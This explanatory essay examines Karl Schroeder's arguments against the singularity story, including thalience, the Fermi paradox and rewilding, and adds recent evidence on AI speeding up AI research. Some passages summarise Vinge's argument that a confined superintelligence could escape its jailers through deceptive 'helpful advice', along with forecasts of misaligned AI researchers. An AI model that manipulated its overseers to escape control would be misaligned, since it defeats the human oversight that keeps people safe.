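# Karl Schroeder on the singularity, posthumanism and the limits of superintelligence

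## The singularity story and Schroeder's first alternative, thalience (1993 to 2005)

Karl Schroeder (born 1962) is a Canadian science fiction novelist and professional futurist. Since 2000 he has challenged the idea of the singularity, the point at which machines more intelligent than humans drive change so fast that people before it cannot foresee what follows. Digital Podcast, summarising a long interview with him, reports that he considers it possible but not probable. In 2005 the Canadian army hired him to write *Crisis in Zefra*, a 27,000-word scenario about peacekeepers in an imaginary African city-state, as Schroeder recounts in *My first novel*, a page of his website. In 2011 he took a master's degree in strategic foresight at OCAD University in Toronto, with a thesis on using fiction in foresight work, as Schroeder (2012) mentions in *Masters degree, blogging*. He makes much of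 his argument in novels, so it matters whether a given line expresses a character's view or his own.

### The story he was answering

The standard text is a paper that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after. The argument goes roughly like this:

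1. Computer hardware keeps improving until it matches the brain, and at some point after that somebody builds a machine as intelligent as a person. (Vinge allowed for other routes, among them networks that "wake up" and biological enhancement of human minds. He said the event would surprise him if it came before 2005 or after 2030.)
2. Whoever can build a human-level machine can build a better one soon afterwards.
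3. The better machine speeds up all progress, including the design of still more intelligent machines, and each round takes less time than the one before.
4. The old rules stop applying, perhaps very suddenly. People are then about as able to follow events as animals are to follow human affairs.

Vinge credited the third step to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion". He called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge thought there was no hope of meeting that condition, writing that such a machine would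 no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

He also thought that nobody could stop or contain the process. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. He argued that locking the machine up would fail too, comparing it to a person imprisoned at home by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" for the jailers that also led to escape.

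In the paper, Vinge separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind, even at enormous speed, might never reach a single human insight. He admitted that strong superhumanity was hard to describe and that most speculation tacitly assumed the weak sort. Schroeder's alternative starts more or less from this neglected idea of a mind different in kind from ours, but it doesn't rank such a mind above us. The mind could be incomprehensible to us without being a superintelligence (an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field).

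### Robots on the Moon

Schroeder calls this thalience, the state of an artificial mind that understands the world in its own categories rather than ones inherited from its makers. The word comes from *Ventus* (2000), his first solo novel. The book opens with an epigraph from *The Successor to Science*, an invented work of 2076, which compares the computer to Frankenstein's monster and raises the question of whether the computer's wisdom is only our own, repeated back to us. A manifesto within the novel defines thalience as an attempt to let nature speak in a voice that is not "ours in disguise".

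Schroeder set out the reasoning in his own name in an essay on thalience as a "successor to science". FoAM, an arts group that took up the idea, reproduces the opening passage on its page *Thalience*. In it, Schroeder asks whether one could separate the activity of science from the people who do it. He imagines a bot that does physics experiments and builds an internal model of the world from the results. The first version just stacks blocks and knocks them over. Later versions are more sophisticated, and engineers combine them with self-reproducing machines, seed the Moon with them and leave them to share findings and refine their models.

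The Spanish translator of Schroeder's *Ventus* (2023) quotes the next steps of the argument in a foreword. Schroeder supposes that the machines may invent their own semantics, without being given concepts like "particle", "force" or "energy", and asks whether their physics would look like ours. He grants that it would give the same results for the same inputs, since it has to work, but leaves open whether a human could follow the theory. If several models turn out to be equally valid, someone must choose among them, so he gives "thalience" a second meaning, the art of choosing the model with the most human face. He then goes on to new mythologies, possibly religions, which would differ from all earlier ones in being objectively true.

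So the essay mixes two ideas, either of which could fail without the other failing. The first is a claim that machines could arrive at working theories in concepts nobody gave them. The second is a proposal for what people might do with a surplus of such theories.

Schroeder supported the claim about machines with an everyday example in an interview with Gautham Shenoy for FactorDaily. An autonomous aircraft embodies a theory of aerodynamics and flies by it with no human around. If the theory were merely a human construct, he said, the aircraft could not take off and land. This is a decent argument that the theory reflects something outside human minds, but it does not show that the concepts are the aircraft's own, because engineers put them there. Schroeder seems to know this, since he said that present-day planetary rovers simply follow the algorithms people gave them, and he called thalience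 a thought experiment "for now".

Schroeder's proposal about choosing between theories is weaker. His favourite example is that quantum mechanics and relativity are both "true" yet contradict each other, so perhaps we should ask which we like best. In a 2013 thread about the essay, *Thalience and transapient perspective*, a member of the forum of Orion's Arm, a collaborative science fiction project, raised three objections. The first was that the two theories are not rival accounts of the same thing, since they describe the universe at wildly different scales and physicists have yet to join them; string theory and loop quantum gravity would be a fairer pair. The second was that when two theories explain everything equally well, we should follow Occam's razor and choose the one with fewer assumptions, whichever we like. The third was that religions make claims nobody can test, so having several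 working theories could not make a religion scientifically valid.

The first count is right, and it defeats the example. The third seems right too, at least for any religion whose claims go beyond its physics. The appeal to Occam's razor is weaker, because the number of assumptions a theory needs depends on the vocabulary used to count them. A law that takes one line in the Moon robots' concepts might take forty pages in ours, and vice versa. Physics already has a mild example of the kind Schroeder wanted. Newton's account of motion by forces and the later account by "least action" start from different ideas but give the same predictions for ordinary mechanical systems, and physicists use whichever suits the problem.

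### The Winds

*Ventus* shows how thalience might go wrong. Before any settlers arrive on the planet of that name, its designers fill it with intelligent nanotechnology to make it habitable. Schroeder (2012) explains in *Alien Phenomenology, Object Oriented Ontology, and Ventus* how this was supposed to work. The machinery in a tree would work out that it was a tree, the machinery in a rock that it was a rock, and each thing would tell the settlers what it could do for them ("I am mint, you can eat me"). No designer could list everything on a planet in advance, so the system had to be able to invent categories. But the categories it invented did not include "the people we are here to serve". When the colonists landed, the machines, which later generations call the Winds, destroyed their technology and absorbed them into the ecosystem as something like wildlife.

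Will Sargent analyzed the communication problem in Terse Systems' *Thalience and the Semantic Web*, an essay that Schroeder quotes on his own site. The Winds had revised their concepts several times to manage a planetary ecology, and their idea of identity had become fluid, because a grain of sand may become part of a rock and then part of a brick. A person can talk to one grain but has no hope of talking to the desert. Sargent argues that the trouble lies in the concepts, not in a lack of words. Some of the Winds still speak the language the colonists brought, and the compromise between that language and the new one saves the humans from being wiped out.

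The Winds do the job they were built for, but under a description of the world that has drifted away from the one their builders had in mind. This does not require Vinge's runaway, and the Winds do not outwit their makers, escape from a box or pursue power. In her review of the book for Reactor, *The interesting question of thalience* (2009), the novelist Jo Walton noted that instead of the usual single, Rapture-like singularity, its universe has singularities all the time, and they mostly cause no trouble. She also noted that what looks like a rebellion to the humans is what gives the Winds a point of view at all. One character describes thalience from the machine's side, as the dream of no longer fearing that every thought is "just the regurgitation of some human's thoughts".

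Schroeder largely sympathizes with the dream. He denies that *Ventus* is a cautionary tale about technology run amok and says he wanted to write about how objects see other objects. In the plot, however, the same capacity that makes the Winds independent and useful also throws the settlers back to the stone age. On the book's own account, a designer cannot have the independence and usefulness without that collapse.

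When Shenoy raised Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about the danger of AI, Schroeder called the "rampaging AI" an immature picture of intelligence. He said that thinking is always about something and always works through a body (the view called enactivism), so what an AI wants depends on what it takes itself to be. His example was the Mighty Brick from his novel *Ashes of Candesce*, an AI that believes it is one particular brick on a floor. It may have godlike intelligence, but it wants only to go on being a brick. The example answers the claim that intelligence as such wants to take over, but it offers little reassurance, because a brick needs almost nothing. The Winds take themselves to be the ecology of a planet, which has many requirements, some of which exclude the settlers' advanced technology.

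### The dignity of the real

In *Lady of Mazes* (2005), a prequel to *Ventus*, Schroeder reversed the question and asked how people treat a reality that is not about them. Its heroine, Livia Kodaly, lives among "manifolds", shared artificial realities that AI systems sustain by watching what their inhabitants value. One manifold, built around music, has lost all its people but persists because they left a single drum beating, driven by water dripping from a barrel. Livia's peers want to close the manifold and take over its resources, but she sneaks in at night and replaces the failing drum. She later explains that she was honouring the dignity of a reality independent of her own.

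Seven years later, Schroeder used that phrase as the title of a post, *The dignity of the real*. He said in it that philosophers had caught up with him, meaning speculative realism and its offshoot object-oriented ontology, a loose movement that includes Graham Harman, Quentin Meillassoux and Jane Bennett. Its members reject what Meillassoux named correlationism, the belief that we can speak of things only as they are for us and never as they are in themselves. Schroeder traces this belief to Kant. Livia starts the novel as a correlationist. By the end she still holds that "reality is always mediated", but she no longer believes that nothing is real outside the relation between humans and their world. Schroeder wrote that this combination puts him in substantial agreement with Harman.

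The post also redefines thalience as what you get when entities that are clearly objects behave in ways supposedly open only to subjects. This is looser than "a mind with its own categories", and it may explain why the link to the philosophers is weaker than Schroeder suggests. For an object-oriented philosopher, a brick already has its own reality without any AI in it. Kant said the thing in itself is permanently hidden. Schroeder adds the idea that engineers could do something about this, and his reply to Shenoy was roughly to ask why we shouldn't give the thing in itself a voice.

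A Kantian could reply that a machine with its own concepts would be one more observer filtering the world. We would gain a second mediated view, but not access to the thing in itself. That second view would still be very valuable, because where two independent sets of concepts agreed, we would have some reason to think the agreement was not a product of either one.

### Whose categories?

All of this depends on being able to tell when a machine's categories are its own, and Schroeder never gives a test for that. A concept that translates smoothly into ours may be a human one that the machine picked up in training and reshuffled. If we can't translate a concept at all, we have no obvious way to distinguish it from noise. Checking whether the concept helps predict experimental results can help rule out noise, but it is less useful for showing that the concept is the machine's own, because recombined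 human ideas can also lead to correct predictions.

Some machine-learning research bears on this. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and colleagues proposed that neural networks come to represent the world in similar ways even when they learn from different data for different purposes. A network turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, and items it treats as similar get lists that are close together. The researchers gave 78 vision models the same photographs and checked whether the models agreed on which photographs were closest to each other. The more capable models agreed with one another more. The researchers then used captioned pictures to compare vision models with language models, and found that the better language models agreed more closely with the vision models. Even so, the highest score between a vision model and a language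 model was only about 0.16, where 1 would mean that both models placed the same items closest together in every case.

Later work supported the result but narrowed it. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and colleagues translated the lists of numbers one text model uses to represent text into those of another without any matched examples, which should be impossible unless the two share much of their structure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that bigger networks score as more alike partly because of a statistical artefact. Once they corrected for it, most of the similarity in overall structure disappeared, but similarity in which items are neighbours remained.

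This agreement between models fits Schroeder's claim that models are constrained by the world and not only by their makers. It also counts against the hope of a truly foreign physics, because if capable minds converge, the Moon robots may well describe physics in terms close to ours. But the evidence is weak either way, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions and text. The models may agree because the world has one structure, or because they all learned from human records of it.

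A case from physics is closer to the essay. Mario Krenn's group writes programs that design experiments. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, report that these programs have found set-ups no human physicist could find, for producing complex quantum entanglement and for very sensitive gravitational-wave detectors. Laboratories have built many of them. The physicists usually need weeks to work out why a design succeeds. This resembles Sargent's prediction that people would need something like diplomacy to deal with machine concepts, but the physicists do come to understand the designs. In 2021 the group introduced Theseus, an algorithm that draws its solutions as pared-down graphs, and the researchers can now usually see at once why a design works and apply the idea to new problems.

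It would be a stretch to call any of this thalience. The physicists chose the questions, and although they took weeks to grasp an unfamiliar arrangement, they could then state it in the language of quantum optics. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose ideas *More-than-human science* describes, distinguished a "hybrid scenario", in which people hand parts of science to computers, from an "automated scenario", in which computers take it over completely. Krenn's programs fit the hybrid scenario, while Schroeder's robots fit the automated one. People also still judge success. To find out whether AI-generated research ideas were interesting, Krenn's group asked more than a hundred research leaders at the Max Planck Society to rate them.

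Krenn and Champion want criteria for understanding that would apply to a machine as well as to a person. They start from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. That is hard to check in a computer, which might be calculating all the time, so Krenn and Champion recast it as a test of teaching, related to the Turing test. This test is poorly suited to Schroeder's purposes, because a mind with concepts far from ours could understand physics well and still be terrible at teaching it.

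The closest relative of the block-stacking bot in their essay is a simpler program that plays video games where points are rare. Researchers reward it for taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and such agents learn to play many games without using the score at all. People designed the games, but nobody specifies what the agents should explore. To look for thalience, one could put such an agent in a physical setting, keep human text and labels away from it, and have its interpreters write the best translation of its model they can. If the agent still predicted correctly in cases where the translation failed, there would be some reason to think it had a category we lack.

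## Why greater intelligence might not bring lasting dominance (2002 to 2009)

Vinge's story requires a machine that can outthink people, and it also assumes that the most intelligent party will become dominant and stay dominant. Between 2002 and 2009 Schroeder gave three reasons to doubt that assumption. Two first appeared as speeches by characters in his novels, and he later gave both in his own name. The other comes from an essay about climate change.

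### Crocodiles

*Permanence* (2002) is a novel about the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the apparent likelihood of alien civilizations and the absence of any sign of them. In the story, people have faster-than-light ships and have searched the Galaxy for centuries without finding a technological species much like themselves. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, thought the novel's explanation deserved to be treated as a scientific hypothesis. In an essay also titled *Permanence*, he pointed out that the puzzle has become harder because Earth-like planets in the Galaxy are on average about 6.4 billion years old, while Earth is 4.6 billion years old. A typical alien biosphere has therefore had a head start of nearly two billion years.

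The novel's explanation begins with the claim that intelligence is a trait like any other, so natural selection preserves it only while it helps its owners survive and reproduce. Consciousness helps a species deal with unforeseen situations. Once the species has mastered a problem, the skill becomes instinct. One character argues that people must once have thought hard about throwing rocks and spears, and now they throw without thinking. A species that mastered physics would come to handle quantum mechanics in the same way, and could eventually maintain all its technology without thinking.

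Technology is also fragile. The character imagines people moving into a swamp full of crocodiles and either draining it or using clever equipment to live there. Over thousands or millions of years they will face uprisings, system failures, religious wars and mad bombers. The first time one of these breaks the society that maintains the equipment, the crocodiles take the swamp back, because all they have to do is swim and eat. Something similar happened to Dis, a civilization about three billion years old. Its people learned from old records that every earlier galactic civilization had met this end. They tried to avoid it, but over the ages fitter descendants that needed no tools, culture or history replaced them on all their worlds.

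If this is the usual course of events, the Galaxy could be full of life but have almost nobody to talk to. In the novel, no species has ever evolved into a state above consciousness, and Ćirković explained that no environment requires one. He also noted that, in this view, faster evolution only hastens the decline, so a runaway singularity like Vinge's would bring its beneficiaries to the same end sooner.

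The two halves of the argument do not fit together well. Mastery makes thought unnecessary only if surprises stop, but the crocodiles get their swamp back because surprises continue. The halves also have different consequences. Descendants who fly starships by instinct are no longer conscious but are as powerful as before, and a machine with no inner life could dominate people just as thoroughly. Such descendants would not explain the Galaxy's silence either. Ćirković cites the palaeontologist David Raup, who speculated that animals on other planets might evolve radio communication by natural selection and use it for much longer than any culture would. Only the crocodile half, in which the technology disappears, leads to both a quiet Galaxy and an end to dominance.

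Ćirković answered that half by arguing that a civilization could see the danger coming and build "concentric rings" of safety mechanisms, each starting up when the ones before it fail. Any single ring will fail eventually, but the builders can keep adding new ones. As an invented example, suppose there are six rings, each has a one in ten chance of failing in a given century, and the survivors repair all damage before the next century begins. All six would then fail together about once in 100 million years. This assumes the failures are independent, though, and a religious war is the kind of event that disables several rings at once. The rings also protect better against sudden breakdowns than against the slow replacement that ended Dis, because the descendants of the people who maintain them gradually lose interest.

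About a year later, Ćirković returned to the subject with two biologists and a longer list of objections. *Adaptationism Fails to Resolve Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, Dragićević and Berić-Bjedov, 2005) calls the view it criticizes adaptationism, after the doctrine that natural selection explains most traits of living things. The objection most relevant to the singularity is that intelligent machines may replace their biological makers. Such machines could redesign themselves on purpose, and we have no good reason to expect their history to follow natural selection. Schroeder could answer that machines which copy themselves with small errors and compete for resources would be subject to selection whatever their designers intended. But a designer can check copies for errors far more strictly than biology does, so the selection pressure might be weak for a very long time.

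Ćirković and colleagues also argued that intelligence is better described as adaptability, the ability to keep adjusting as conditions change, and so should not be treated as just another trait. This seems right, and it fits the character's account of what consciousness is for. Their complaint that the hypothesis needs a limit to knowledge is less convincing. Against such a limit, they cite Gödel's theorem, which implies that no single consistent set of axioms captures all the truths of arithmetic, and cosmological theories with infinitely many universes. But selection favors only knowledge that helps its owner survive, and there might be a limit to that knowledge even if there is none in mathematics.

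They also express the paradox as an inequality. Without decline, the sky is silent only if the total time needed to form a planet, evolve toolmakers and build a visible civilization exceeds the age of the Galaxy. To allow for decline, they add its length to that total, so a slower decline makes the silence easier to explain. This seems backwards, because a civilization that declines more slowly stays visible for longer.

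Ćirković and colleagues' best argument against the hypothesis as an explanation for the silence is that civilizations leave things behind. Even if the technological phase always ends, it might last millions of years, long enough to build a Dyson shell, an array of structures around a star that captures most of its energy. Like the pyramids, such a shell would probably long outlive its builders, and preliminary searches in the Sun's neighbourhood have found none. They also suggest that gamma-ray bursts from collapsing or colliding stars may once have been frequent enough to wipe out complex life across much of the Galaxy, however well adapted, and may only recently have become rare enough to give intelligent species time to develop. They granted that none of their arguments was decisive, but concluded that Schroeder's solution was quite unlikely.

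In the blog post *The Deepening Paradox*, Schroeder (2011) conceded much of this. He wrote that Ćirković and other astrophysicists had not disproved his central contention but had shown that "it's not a show-stopper". Even if every interstellar civilization is doomed, he said, nobody has given a credible reason why one of them could not send out self-copying probes that outlive it. He added that *Permanence* contains this scenario. In the novel, an ancient species sends out waves of self-copying machines to exterminate potential competitors, and such machines could go on enforcing their makers' wishes long after the makers had gone.

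The crocodile argument does make permanent supremacy look doubtful for any species that has to keep a complicated society running. But the decline takes at least thousands of years, and Vinge was writing about the next thirty years.

### Too late to help

Schroeder turned to the nearer future in *No time for the singularity*, a 2008 essay for the environmental website Worldchanging. He assumed for the sake of argument that the singularity was real and about 25 years away, and that the resulting machines would either help people turn the Earth into a paradise or act without regard for them. He argued that this would be too late to deal with climate change. Official climate projections were far too conservative, he wrote. Arctic changes that scientists had expected in twenty years were already under way, spring was arriving two weeks earlier in North America, and the worst cases in public debate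 left out the possible release of methane from the ocean floor. Unless people solved the problem "within the next decade", even a godlike machine could not help, because no amount of thinking could undo irreversible damage. People would have to transform civilization themselves, mostly with things they already had, such as wind power. He advised his fellow science fiction writers to forget the singularity because it was irrelevant even if it was real.

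The Worldchanging version also has a short scene, quoted in *End of the Week, End of the World*, a post on the website of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase. An AI becomes superconscious in the last research laboratory in the world while rioters kick in the doors. It announces that it knows the answer, but a starving fundamentalist pulls the plug before the AI can reveal it.

The scene and the appeal to thermodynamics are separate arguments. Thermodynamics rules out less than Schroeder suggested. The Earth constantly receives energy from the Sun, and with enough energy and equipment people can remove carbon dioxide from the air. Extinct species are a better example of something that even a very intelligent machine might be unable to restore. The scene makes the more interesting point that a mind, however intelligent, depends on a power supply, a building and some public order until it can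 provide these for itself. The rioter does not stay to listen, so the machine cannot save itself by giving helpful advice, which is how Vinge's imprisoned machine escapes its jailers.

Both arguments require the collapse to come first, which looks unlikely on present evidence. Schroeder's decade ended in 2018 with the climate problem unsolved but the laboratories still open. His 25-year period ends in 2033, and AI seems to be ahead of that schedule.

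The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They reviewed internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck slowing progress.

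The size of the speed-up is less certain than its direction. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The result may not apply to messier work that is hard to grade. METR also understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might soon change. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

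Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its timelines, mainly because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Such forecasts change quickly. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the speed-up they now infer from METR's figures had a probability under 4%. Still, Schroeder's date of 2033 would look too early only if their forecasts were off by about five years.

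His practical advice still holds, even though his dates were wrong. A government that delays cutting emissions because AI may soon fix the climate is still gambling, and any superintelligence would need time to build things. But his essay mainly treats the singularity as a rescue that might come too late. For anyone who thinks a superintelligence would override people's interests, an early arrival would be worse than a late one.

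### When everyone can copy everything

In *The Sunless Countries* (2009), Schroeder makes an argument that would apply even if superintelligence arrived on time and lasted. It concerns what he calls the technological maximum, the state in which everyone can quickly evolve any possible machine, so nobody keeps a technical advantage. In a definition that accompanies blogger Nikola Danaylov's interview with him (*Karl Schroeder*, 2012), Schroeder explains that a civilization reaches the maximum when it has systems that can rapidly perform natural selection on technological designs.

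As one of the novel's characters explains it, everybody has the same perfect model of physics. To design a machine, you generate many candidates inside the model, test them there, keep those closest to what you want, vary them and repeat. Since the model is perfect, you don't need to test the winner in a laboratory. If a rival produces something new, you select for a machine that does the same thing until "its design eventually pops out". With fast enough calculation, nobody in the universe can build a device that others cannot duplicate, which leads to a stalemate everywhere.

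This would take away the lasting advantage that Vinge gives to the most intelligent party, because a less intelligent rival could find the same inventions by brute search. But "fast enough" is a demanding condition. The number of possible machines is astronomically large, so a party with a thousand times the computing power will usually find the good ones first. The rival also has to know what to select for, which is difficult if the first sign of a new weapon is its use. Even with identical designs, two powers would be unequal if one had ten planets to build with and the other had a moon.

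Schroeder compared the technological maximum to the biological stalemate on Earth before human beings evolved. The comparison supports his opponents' case more than his own, because that stalemate ended when one species began to invent tools much faster than its competitors could evolve defences. He could reply that at the maximum no faster method of invention is left to discover, but then the outcome would depend entirely on how the parties reach the maximum.

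A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose capability doubles every 4 months. This is in line with *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), in which Kokotajlo put the current doubling time of METR's "time horizon" at 4 months and Lifland put it at 4.5. (The time horizon measures how long a software task AI can complete, counted in the time the task takes a person.) One party is 12 months, or three doublings, ahead of another, so it is eight times as capable. Both follow the same curve up to the technological maximum, set here at 1,024 units.

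| Month | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 times |
| 12 | 64 | 8 | 8 times |
| 24 | 512 | 64 | 8 times |
| 28 | 1,024 | 128 | 8 times |
| 32 | 1,024 | 256 | 4 times |
| 36 | 1,024 | 512 | 2 times |
| 40 | 1,024 | 1,024 | none |

The eightfold advantage lasts until the leader reaches the ceiling, then shrinks, and disappears when the follower reaches the ceiling too. The absolute gap is widest, at 896 units, when the leader reaches the ceiling. Schroeder is right that the two are equal by month 40, but by then the leader has had more than three years to stop the follower from catching up.

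The follower falls further behind if the leader's AI speeds up its own development. If the leader's capability doubles every 2 months instead of every 4, while the follower carries on as before, the advantage after a year is 64 times. The leader reaches the ceiling in month 14 and is alone there for 26 months instead of 12. These figures don't prove that eight or 64 times the capability is enough to defeat a rival, since a longer time horizon on software tasks does not translate directly into power. But Schroeder's argument concerns the end state, so it gives no reason to think that such an advantage isn't enough.

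People who worry about AI risk mostly fear the transition. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to give a superhuman AI researcher the goals its developers intend, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put humanity in an extremely bad position. The transition may already have started. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

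Lifland and colleagues also expect that China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and maybe the model itself. Theft would close the gap early, taking the place of Schroeder's simulated selection. But if the stolen system were misaligned, this would not make anyone much safer, because there would then be two misaligned systems. Matching a rival's technology does not ensure safety even at a true technological maximum. If everyone can duplicate any machine, everyone can duplicate the most destructive one, and a stalemate holds only as long as nobody is willing to use it.

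## Rewilding, posthumanism and the silent sky (2011 to 2012)

Rewilding is Schroeder's answer to the question of what a civilization would build once it reached the technological maximum and could build anything. In this long-term scenario, the distinction between natural and artificial systems disappears. Thinking and most other work spread into the surroundings, whereas in the singularity story thinking accumulates in ever better machines.

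### The ballplayer and the wetland

The definition Schroeder gave Danaylov starts with a baseball player catching a high fly ball. The player runs backward, holding up his glove so that it covers the ball, and keeps a fixed angle between his arm and the horizon. He doesn't work out the trajectory. The method works because, if the line from his eye to the ball keeps the same slope while the ball gets closer, the ball has to arrive where he is. Schroeder calls such tricks "partial programs" because the brain runs only part of the procedure and the physical world does the rest.

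Rewilding applies this to a whole economy. A city that needs clean water can build a treatment plant, or it can use a wetland that already filters water. In a 2014 interview in Lightspeed magazine, Schroeder gave the real example of the Toronto Greenbelt, whose wetlands purify the water that flows through the city into Lake Ontario. Replacing them with treatment plants would cost billions of dollars. He suggested giving the watershed its own corporation so that it could sell this service, and connected the proposal to thalience.

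Schroeder wants people to work in partnership with nature, but he doesn't want them to aim any lower because of it. Where only a reactor will do, they should go ahead with the reactor, and they should turn to nature when it can do the same job. This is a sensible and fairly modest rule for engineers. But a society that followed it would use wetlands for some jobs and reactors for others, and anyone could still tell the natural systems from the artificial ones. That distinction would disappear only if natural systems could do nearly everything a civilization wants to do, and Schroeder offers little reason to expect that.

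### From missing probes to invisible civilizations

He makes a much stronger claim in *The Deepening Paradox*, which he wrote in response to a new paper on the Fermi paradox. In that paper, Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, estimated how many self-copying alien probes should be in our solar system by multiplying four numbers:

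- the number of societies that have ever arisen in the Galaxy, counting each colony separately (100,000 to 10 billion)
- the fraction that send out such probes (at least a tenth)
- the number of missions each of them launches (1 to 10)
- the fraction of the Galaxy each mission reaches (at least a hundredth)

The lowest values give 100 probes here now, and the highest give 100 billion. Wiley meant the result to be absurd, and said so. The probes would have had plenty of time to spread, since published estimates for filling the Galaxy run from 4 million to 300 million years.

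Wiley also attacked the usual explanations for why nobody has come, including one that Schroeder had considered pretty solid. In Geoffrey Landis's percolation model, some colonies lose interest in expanding and can form a shell that traps the colonies still willing to expand. Wiley simulated the model with one change, letting colonies occasionally change their minds. The expansion leaked through the shell and eventually reached everywhere.

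The probe estimate is weakest in its first number, which Wiley took from a rough consensus in the literature. Nobody has observed a society other than ours, and if there are no others, the answer is zero. His calculation shows what people who believe in many civilizations have to explain, but not whether those civilizations exist. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, object that people have barely searched for probes. They calculate that a civilization travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the Galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. But they also cite work suggesting that we would be unlikely to find the remains of a civilization on Earth from more than about 4 million years ago. Wiley thought the best remaining hope for aliens in our Galaxy was Robert Freitas's suggestion that probes are here and we have overestimated how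 easy they are to detect, but Wiley doubted that this could account for millions of them.

Schroeder said he was prepared to take Freitas's idea much further. Arthur C. Clarke had written that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Schroeder's version is that "any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from Nature". Either advanced aliens don't exist, he wrote, or we can't see them because they look like natural systems, and he voted for the latter. The rest of the argument goes something like this:

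1. A search for alien civilizations is really a search for their waste, meaning stray heat, light and radio signals.
2. Successful civilizations become more and more efficient until they waste nothing, so the searches fail.
3. The rival picture of an advanced future has Dyson shells and "Matrioshka brains", vast computers that enclose a star and use all its power. We should be able to see these from Earth, and we don't.
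4. The empty sky is therefore evidence about our own future. It counts against the star-enclosing computers and for rewilding.

The third step is the one aimed at the singularity, because a star-sized computer is roughly what people imagine a runaway intelligence would build.

### How much silence can tell us

We can check the inference with invented numbers. Suppose that before anyone looks, three possibilities are equally likely: nobody else exists, civilizations exist but are invisible, or civilizations exist and build visibly. Silence is certain in the first two cases. In the third, suppose the chance of silence is one in ten, because we may have looked in the wrong places. We get the fourth column by multiplying each starting probability by the chance of silence, then rescaling the results so they add up to 1.

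| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of silence | After silence | Starting probability if others are likely | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody exists | 0.33 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Civilizations are invisible | 0.33 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.475 | 0.83 |
| Civilizations build visibly | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.08 |

So Schroeder is right that the silent sky is strong evidence against civilizations that build things we could see. But the sky would look the same whether the galaxy was empty or home to civilizations we can't detect, and he needs another reason to favor the second explanation.

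He seems to have partly seen this, since he added the condition that the silence is evidence for rewilding if we learn how life began on Earth and it turns out to be common or likely. The last two columns show a version of that case, in which we have other grounds for thinking that other civilizations exist. Invisible civilizations are then the most probable explanation by a wide margin. However, common life would not by itself justify those starting numbers, because the Earth had life for billions of years before anyone built a radio. The 0.83 also covers every way of being invisible, including hiding, staying home and dying young, so rewilding accounts for only part of it.

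In 2011 Schroeder thought the condition was close to being met. Astronomers had found 700 planets around other stars and expected billions of Earthlike ones, which he took as more or less disproving the argument that suitable environments are rare. The count has since passed 6,000, but we still don't know how often life starts in such places. According to Anders Sandberg's summary of *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a paper he wrote with two colleagues, the puzzle appears only if we are overconfident about such numbers. Once the calculation includes our uncertainty, there is a large probability of little or no alien life, even with the optimistic estimates in the literature. The silence then makes it more likely still that life is rare, so on that view Schroeder should have voted the other way.

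### Waste heat

Physics is also a problem for the claim that efficient civilizations disappear from view. An efficient civilization gets more done with the same energy, but it still has to get rid of that energy. Wright and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* that a civilization in a steady state must dispose of energy as fast as it collects or generates it, most naturally as mid-infrared radiation. If a shell of computers catches a tenth of a star's light, it must give off the same amount of energy, however clever the computers are.

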